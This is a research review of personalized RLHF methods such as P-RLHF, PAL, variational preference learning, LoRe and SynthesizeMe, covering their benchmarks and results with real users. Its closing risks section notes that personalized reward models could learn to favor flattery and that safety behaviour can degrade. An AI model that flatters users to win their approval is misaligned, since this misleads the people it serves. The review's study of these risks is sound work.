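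An empty summary is the correct optimum for the rule "always pick the shorter summary." A worker who follows this rule picks the shorter summary with probability 1, which requires an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. That gap outweighs any KL penalty, so the best response is the shortest possible one. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extended the rule beyond its examples. With the generic embedding, it wrote summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO.

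The result confirms that the embedding can represent a preference that conflicts with the majority's. It also shows a danger of learning from comparisons. A real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, but a model trained only on choices between reasonable summaries may never learn when a summary is too short.

The second experiment used six simulated profiles, each treated as one user, with opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style. GPT-4 had made the choices for each profile, and it also judged the trained models' responses to 50 test instructions. P-RLHF won an average of 90.9% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. It also won 70.2% of comparisons with a Tulu-7B model whose prompt stated the user's preference, although P-RLHF was not given that statement.

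Li and colleagues call the prompted model an "oracle", but it had received no preference training, so the 70% may partly reflect the benefits of that training rather than better knowledge of the user. Win rates also varied widely around the average. For the profile that wanted informative responses, P-RLHF won 63% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and only 48% of those with the prompted model.

### Locating a user between prototypes

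*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. The model places options and people in the same space, and each person prefers the option closer to their own ideal point. It can therefore represent someone who likes short responses but finds some of them too short.

PAL assumes that every user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared points, called prototypes. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose the space is a line, with prototypes at 0 and 10 and two responses at 2 and 6. A user with weights 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. The first response is 1 away and the second is 3 away, so this user prefers the first. A user with weights 0.2 and 0.8 has an ideal point at 8 and prefers the second response, which is 2 away, while the first is 6 away.

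The midpoint between responses at 2 and 6 is 4, so one choice between them shows only which side of 4 the user's ideal point is on. If the user picks the response at 6, and then picks a response at 4 over one at 10, their ideal point must lie between 4 and 7, the midpoint of the second pair. A few well-spaced comparisons can therefore locate a user once the prototypes are known.

In the full model, the probability that user $u$ prefers $y_1$ depends on the difference between two squared distances:

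$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = h\big(\|f(x,y_2) - f(a_u)\|^2 - \|f(x,y_1) - f(a_u)\|^2\big), \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

Here $a_u$ is the ideal point, $p_k$ are the $K$ prototypes, $w_{u,k}$ are the user's weights, and $h$ is an increasing function such as the logistic. PAL uses a small neural network, $f$, because distances between a language model's internal representations may not match what people find similar. It learns $f$ and the prototypes from everyone's choices, and each user's weights from that user's choices.

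A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since someone may want brevity in an email and detail in a medical explanation. It scores a response by how closely the response's direction in the space matches the direction the user prefers for that prompt. In both versions, adding a user requires fitting only $K$ weights. Someone who has made no choices can start from the average weights of existing users.

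To test PAL on known disagreements, Chen and colleagues added color filters to pairs of AI-generated images, so that one simulated group preferred red tones and the other preferred blue. When the data had equal numbers of filtered and original pairs, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, while a single reward predicted 75.4%. In another test, simulated users agreed with statements that matched their interests, such as art or mathematics. Accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of interests. Additional prototypes have a drawback, however, since modeling diverse preferences made predictions worse in a separate simulation with too few comparisons per user.

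The conference version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put more emphasis on how little data a new user has to provide. It added larger models, in which training also adjusts the underlying language model, and a test on the length preferences that Li and colleagues had simulated. For users in the training data, the best PAL model predicted 92.8% of choices, slightly more than P-RLHF's 91.0%. For users outside the training data, PAL scored 91.6% and P-RLHF only 55.3%, but PAL had ten comparisons from each new user, while P-RLHF used its generic embedding. The gap mainly shows how much ten comparisons help when users follow one of two simple rules.

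The conference version also proved a bound on PAL's error for new users. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions in the response representation, $N$ is the number of training users, and $m$ is the number of comparisons from the new user. The second term requires $m$ to grow only with the number of prototypes, which can be as low as two, and not with $D$, which is often in the hundreds or thousands. But the first term becomes small only when $N$ is very large, well over a million for $D$ = 1,000. The proof also covers only the first version of PAL with a linear $f$. It explains why prototypes should help, but not why PAL did so well in experiments with far fewer users.

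Prototypes also limit whom PAL can serve. On the line from 0 to 10, no weights can produce an ideal point at 15, so PAL would place a user with that ideal point at 10 and wrongly predict that they prefer a response at 10 to one at 14. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive.

### Inferring a user from a few choices

PAL has to fit weights for each new user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead trained an encoder, a neural network that infers a user's preferences directly from a few labeled pairs. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable $z$, a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes this user's choices different. The distribution has a mean and a variance because a few choices leave some doubt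 about what the user wants. A second network then takes a value of $z$ and a response, and outputs a reward specific to that user.

Training adjusts both networks to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z)\big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average is over users, $D_u$ is the set of labeled pairs from user $u$, and $q(z \mid D_u)$ is the encoder's distribution over $z$. In the first term, $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the rewards for a given $z$, and $y_1$ is the response the user chose. This term rises toward zero as the predictions improve, so maximizing it trains the encoder to put useful information about the user into $z$.

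The KL term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the encoder's distribution close to a fixed or learned starting distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard bell curve. This discourages the encoder from memorizing individual users or being too certain about them. The method is called "variational" because it uses this standard way to approximate a likelihood that would otherwise require averaging over every possible $z$. In the main language experiments, though, Poddar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero. Those experiments support inferring a user from examples, but provide little evidence about whether the encoder's uncertainty is accurate.

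Users' learned rewards can also have very different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for all of them. The researchers' solution was to replace each reward with the average probability that the response beats a sample of others:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\big]$$

This is a Borda score for a single user. Suppose one user's rewards for three responses are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 0, 10 and 20. Comparing each response with the other two turns the first set into about 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81, and the second into about 0, 0.50 and 1. The second user's range shrinks from ten times the first's to about 1.6 times. Each user's ranking stays the same, but, as with groups' rewards, the spacing depends on which other responses are in the sample.

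The encoder's distribution can also help a developer choose what to ask. Poddar and colleagues searched for sets of questions whose answers would give the most information about $z$. In one of their datasets, two types of user both like birds most and rabbits least, but disagree about cats and dogs. One reliable answer about cats and dogs is therefore enough to identify a user's type, which no question about birds and rabbits can do. In simulated control tasks, where an agent had to find a user's preferred goal, this method performed as well as random questioning with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues did not test it on language models.

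The language experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses on several qualities. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one. A larger version added users who cared only about instruction following or truthfulness. Variational preference learning saw up to eight labeled examples from a user before predicting that user's other choices. With GPT-2, the accuracies were:

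| | Single reward | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two simulated users | 49.84% | 74.75% |
| Four simulated users | 53.48% | 61.49% |

The single reward model scored near chance because of how the researchers filtered the data. For the two-user test, they removed every pair on which the users agreed or had no preference. Each remaining pair appeared once with A as the right answer and once with B. A model that cannot tell the users apart must get one of the two wrong, so it scores 50%. With four users, the researchers removed only the pairs on which all four agreed. A single reward model can therefore do slightly better by predicting the majority's choice on the rest.

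Filtering is a fair way to test whether a method can tell users apart, but it exaggerates the benefit in ordinary use. It kept about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs for each of the two users, or roughly 6%. If a method gained 25 percentage points on those pairs and nothing on the others, its overall accuracy would rise by only about 1.6 points. Personalization did not reduce accuracy on data from a single simulated user, where variational preference learning scored 77.16% and an ordinary reward model scored 77.04%.

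### When the model ignores the user

A reward model can ignore the $z$ it receives. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning often suffers "posterior collapse", in which the encoder gives almost the same output for every user. They suggest this happens because noisy choices about long texts are hard to compress into $z$, and because the reward model can already predict many choices from the text alone. Once the reward model ignores $z$, the KL term pulls the encoder toward the same distribution for every user, and the method goes back to learning a single reward for everyone.

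They reran the method with two Llama 3 models. With four simulated users, $z$ collapsed at every KL weight they tried. At the weight used for their main comparison, the smaller model scored 57.03%, compared with 57.07% for a single reward. With two simulated users, $z$ usually stayed active, but the scores were almost equal, at 62.37% and 62.25%. This was probably not an exact replication. A single reward could not reach 62% if the two users disagreed on every pair, so the data must have been less strictly filtered than in the 2024 test. The results still suggest that the large gains from 2024 depend on the data and the model.

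To prevent collapse, Kim and Kim paired every user with a fictitious annotator who makes the opposite choice each time. An extra loss pushes the encoder to give the two annotators similar variances and means that point in opposite directions. An encoder that ignores the choices would give both the same output, so it cannot satisfy this. Kim and Kim also used a more flexible distribution for $z$ and let its influence on the reward vary by user. Together, these changes prevented collapse in every setting and raised the smaller model's accuracy to 61.56% with four users, but only to 63.28% with two.

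### Simpler rewards and written reasoning

Other researchers dropped the encoder. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrowed an idea from recommender systems, which predict a person's ratings by mixing a few patterns found across many people. LoRe learns a small set of basic reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_B$ and gives each user a weight for each one:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{u,b}\,R_b(x,y)$$

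As in PAL, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and a new user needs only new weights. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL's prompt-dependent version is a special case of this formula. LoRe removes the ideal points and, in their experiments, computes all the basic rewards with a single linear layer on top of a frozen reward model. A developer could also train one policy per basic reward and combine the policies using each user's weights, instead of training one for each person.

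One test compared the methods on 1,000 new simulated users, with nine comparisons from each. In the most diverse population, LoRe predicted 93.3% of choices. The older methods, PAL and variational preference learning, both scored 86.5%, a strikingly small gain over using a single reward for all users (86.4%). The test suited LoRe unusually well, because each simulated user's preferences were a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

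*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* applies low-rank adaptation, an efficient way to fine-tune a large model through small added matrices, to all users' reward models jointly. This lets it look for shared structure without assuming that every user's reward relies on the same features of a response.

Reasoning reward models judge responses by reasoning in words, without storing a list of numbers for each user. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read one or a few samples of a person's writing, explain how closely two candidate responses match the person's style, and then score both. Each training example paired text in the author's style with text by another person or a language model. The researchers first trained the model on a larger model's explanations, keeping only those that favored the text in the author's style. They then used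 reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for scoring that text higher, 0 for failing to, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

PersRM-R1 outperformed models of similar size and matched much larger ones on authors who were not in its training data. A new user doesn't have to compare any responses, and a developer can read the model's reasons. But the training rewards resemblance to a person's own writing, which may differ from what that person wants to read. For example, someone who writes long emails may want short answers.

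## Do the methods work on the disagreements of real people?

Most of the 2024 experiments used simulated users, whose disagreements the researchers had built in. The gains have been much smaller with real annotators, partly because the teams that built the best-known preference datasets had tried to keep disagreement out of them.

### How datasets lose disagreement

Chen and colleagues noticed a lack of disagreement while testing PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of around a million choices between AI-generated images. Among the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had labeled, there were only 701 disagreements, an agreement rate of 94.38%. The validation and test sets had 2,714 such pairs and no disagreements. They blamed the rubrics, the written criteria that tell annotators what makes a response good. Annotators who follow a strict rubric report which option fits the criteria,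 which may not be the one they prefer.

Some teams also screen their annotators. TL;DR, a widely used dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, came from annotators who had to agree often enough with the researchers' own answers to keep the job. The dataset had little disagreement between annotators for PAL to model. PAL's accuracy for annotators in the training data was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. An early version of P-RLHF reached 61.72%, but this is weak evidence that it represents users better, because it fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters, while PAL trained about 600,000 parameters on top of a small ready-made text encoder.

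Disagreement also goes unrecorded when the candidate responses are too alike. An annotator who wants a religious perspective cannot show it by choosing between two secular answers. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. The paper also introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons between responses that a model was prompted to make different from one another. The added variety makes disagreements easier to learn, but it may also make them look more common than they are in everyday use.

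### P-RLHF on PRISM

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, was designed to record differences between people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, talked to several language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses. They also described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. The dataset has 8,011 conversations, an average of five to six per person, so it contains little about each participant.

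Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on PRISM with P-RLHF and compared it with the same model trained with ordinary DPO. Both models received the participants' descriptions of themselves. GPT-4o judged the responses while playing the part of each participant, using their profile and feedback. The best version of P-RLHF had a win rate of 65.79%.

That figure comes from 76 samples and 20 participants, and a tie counted as a win for both sides. P-RLHF won or tied 50 of the 76 comparisons, so if 24 of those were ties, each model won 26. Ten of the participants were new to the model, so it had their descriptions but only the generic user embedding. Any gain for those ten must have come from something other than a learned personal embedding.

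Li and colleagues also trained a version without the descriptions. Its win rate was 51.32% on the same 20 participants, but 65.38% on a larger sample of 70 participants and 256 conversation turns. The larger test is better evidence that P-RLHF learns something useful from choices alone. The 14-point difference also shows that a test on 20 people is unreliable. In both tests, a language model judged the responses based on what it predicted each person would like.

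### Independent comparisons

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. One synthetic dataset used the six simulated profiles on which Li and colleagues had tested P-RLHF, and the other used eight existing reward models as "users". A reward-model version of P-RLHF was the most accurate on both. It beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%, and variational preference learning was less accurate than both.

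The third dataset was TL;DR, limited to the five annotators who had labeled the most pairs. Every method performed about equally well on it except one that put past choices in a prompt. Dong and colleagues had predicted this from the data. At least one of the five annotators dissented on 49% of the pairs, compared with 100% for the six simulated profiles. Always predicting the majority's choice would have been right 81% to 87% of the time, depending on the annotator, so personalization had little room to improve accuracy.

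*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, PersonalRewardBench, with 854 real users drawn from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The researchers kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that GPT-4o-mini considered suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five AI judges tended to disagree. An ordinary reward model, fine-tuned on everyone's choices, still beat PAL and variational preference learning by a wide margin. However, it was trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, and the personalized methods were not. The result is a good reason to collect plenty of ordinary preference data first, but it doesn't reliably show how much personal information helps.

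*One Adapts to Any* (2026) compared the methods on more equal terms, though it also promoted a rival method, Meta Reward Modeling. Meta Reward Modeling resembles LoRe, but it trains the starting weights so that a few of a user's choices are enough to adapt them. Most of the methods used the same underlying reward model to represent responses, and the researchers repeated each test on 20 random splits of the users. The table shows accuracy in both comparisons. The last column is for each team's own method. For Ryan and colleagues, this is an ordinary reward model that is also given a written description of the user.

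| Comparison | Single reward | PAL | Variational preference learning | Team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 68.3% | 56.7% | 54.9% | 69.7% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 64.3% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | 64.4% | 61.5% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| *One Adapts to Any*, TL;DR | 68.1% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 69.3% |

Neither 2024 method beat a single reward in any row. Variational preference learning did better than PAL on PRISM in both comparisons. On Chatbot Arena the margin of error was more than 5 points either way, too wide to separate them. None of these comparisons includes P-RLHF alongside the other two, so its place in the ranking rests on the synthetic datasets of Dong and colleagues. Meta Reward Modeling gained 0.5 points over a single reward on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR. (With a newer underlying model it reached 65.3% and 69.7%,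 but most of its rivals did not have that advantage.)

The TL;DR row also suggests that personal differences are not the main source of error. For each of the five busiest annotators, the majority's choice matched theirs at least 81% of the time, but a single reward model is right about 68% of the time. Predicting shared preferences better would therefore improve accuracy far more than learning how annotators differ.

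It is still unclear how many labels each user must supply. PRISM's handful of conversations per person seems too few. On TL;DR, going from 100 to 150 labels per training annotator raised the accuracy of variational preference learning from 67.6% to 67.8%, but also raised that of the single reward model from 67.8% to 68.1%. The encouraging results come from simulated users. Dong and colleagues found that, on one of the synthetic datasets, 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user brought Group Preference Optimization, a method that learns to predict choices from examples, close to the accuracy of reward models trained on 100,000 comparisons per user.

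Average accuracy also doesn't show how badly a method serves some people. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, every method in *One Adapts to Any* did worse than a coin toss, and Meta Reward Modeling got about 38% right. Some of this is bad luck, because each user had only around three test conversations and this group was picked out afterwards for its low scores.

### Putting the user in the prompt

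A developer can also skip the special training and describe the user in a language model's prompt. Ryan and colleagues tested several ways of doing this by having Llama 3.1 8B predict which response a user had chosen. On PRISM, accuracy was 52.8% with no information about the user, 54.1% with demographic details, and 54.2% with a list of facts from earlier conversations.

Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, reached 55.2%. It prompts a language model to guess why the user made each past choice and keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. The model then writes a short persona from these explanations, and the final prompt combines the persona with the user's most informative past choices. On Chatbot Arena, the method raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6%. In a test with a larger Llama model on the same dataset, each additional past choice added about 0.8 points, up to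 15 choices, the most tested. Stronger models benefited less. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about a point on PRISM and lost nearly two on Chatbot Arena.

The personas were only loosely accurate. PRISM participants had said in a sentence or two what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona matched its participant's statement. It classified 56% of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama as matches, compared with about 46% of randomly paired personas and statements.

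Giving a reward model a user's raw history can make its predictions worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell when reward models were given a list of the user's earlier questions. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate trained model first turned the history into a list of what the user would want from the answer. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which has its own rival method, used SynthesizeMe to choose among 64 candidate texts for each user. SynthesizeMe's choices achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random choice. The test scored texts by their word overlap with what the user had written, which is a narrow measure of preference.

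Commercial assistants also personalize through text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions product features that store memories about each user. The list of facts that Ryan and colleagues tested imitated ChatGPT's memory, with a language model adding one to five observations after each interaction. Even if the gain in accuracy is small, a memory has considerable advantages over a user embedding, because it needs no pairwise comparisons or new training and keeps working when the company replaces the underlying model.

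### Do people prefer personalized responses?

The evidence that reward models more accurate at predicting choices lead to better responses is weak. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their accuracy on PersonalRewardBench, then used each one to select a small language model's responses or to train that model. A larger model scored the responses against a list of each user's requirements. The correlation between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by response score was between 0.03 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical order. On Ma and colleagues' own benchmark it was 0.26 to 0.37, but with only six models that could easily be chance.

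Their benchmark has another weakness as a test of personalization. It contains only one question per user, so methods such as PAL had no earlier choices to learn from, and PAL scored close to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash got 72% to 76% right without knowing anything about the users, so the "personal" answers must have been recognizably better in general. Human raters also scored them higher for helpfulness.

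*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used human judges instead. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a generic response and a personalized one, which drew on facts from real users' chat histories that annotators had marked as relevant. Three annotators then compared the two. They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. On average, they slightly preferred the personalized responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude, but personalization made the responses of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

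The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so they may have missed details that the users would have appreciated. "No better" also includes ties. Even so, the language models that judged the same responses rated personalization more favorably than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, which made no difference to the annotators. This casts some doubt on the win rates P-RLHF received from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

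Models also personalize too readily. Given a prompt and a fact about the user, annotators labeled the fact relevant to the answer about 20% of the time, while the models did so 40% to 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the annotators' judgments, and people then agreed that 61% of the facts it selected were relevant, up from 27%. It may be easier to teach models when to ignore a user's profile than to teach them to write a response that fits it.

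### Risks and limits

Personalization might weaken a model's safety behavior. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at recognizing safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% on the two synthetic datasets, where the simulated users' preferences were extreme, but hardly changed on TL;DR. Any narrow training can make a model forget other skills. The test also covered only reward models, not a finished chatbot's responses. Ryan and colleagues recommend running a personalized reward model alongside a separate system that checks every response against fixed rules, which would protect users even if the reward model got worse.

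Flattery is harder to guard against, because a user who likes being agreed with will choose agreeable answers, and the reward model will learn to favor them. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could amplify flattery, and Dong and colleagues add the risks of filter bubbles and political polarization, but neither team measured these effects. Personalizing only an answer's presentation, such as its length and format, might help. But a choice between two responses does not reveal whether the user preferred the content or the presentation, so a model trained on comparisons may learn both. A written persona lets users see and correct the system's description of them, but this will not help users who are happy with the flattery.

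Any system that adapts to people has to keep information about them. Zhang and colleagues grouped the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, by scrambled internet address and then extracted personal facts from each group. Some of these facts were wrong. A single translation request was recorded as "is learning French", and the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter were recorded as the user's own. In a test on 250 facts, using a small model trained to flag unsupported claims and then rewriting them raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to more than 90%. Better accuracy does not show that the user agreed to be profiled, and Zhang and colleagues argue that users should control what a system remembers and when it uses that information.

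Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues addressed early on who should set the limits of personalization, in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that proposed tiers of control. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can switch off, model providers would add their own, and users would adjust the model's behavior within those limits. Dong and colleagues see this kind of personalization as more democratic, because a few researchers and companies now decide how a model should behave for everyone. That gain is limited to the lowest tier, where users can ask for shorter answers or a different political perspective but have no say in the provider's restrictions. Kasirzadeh accused the field of skipping this question of authority.
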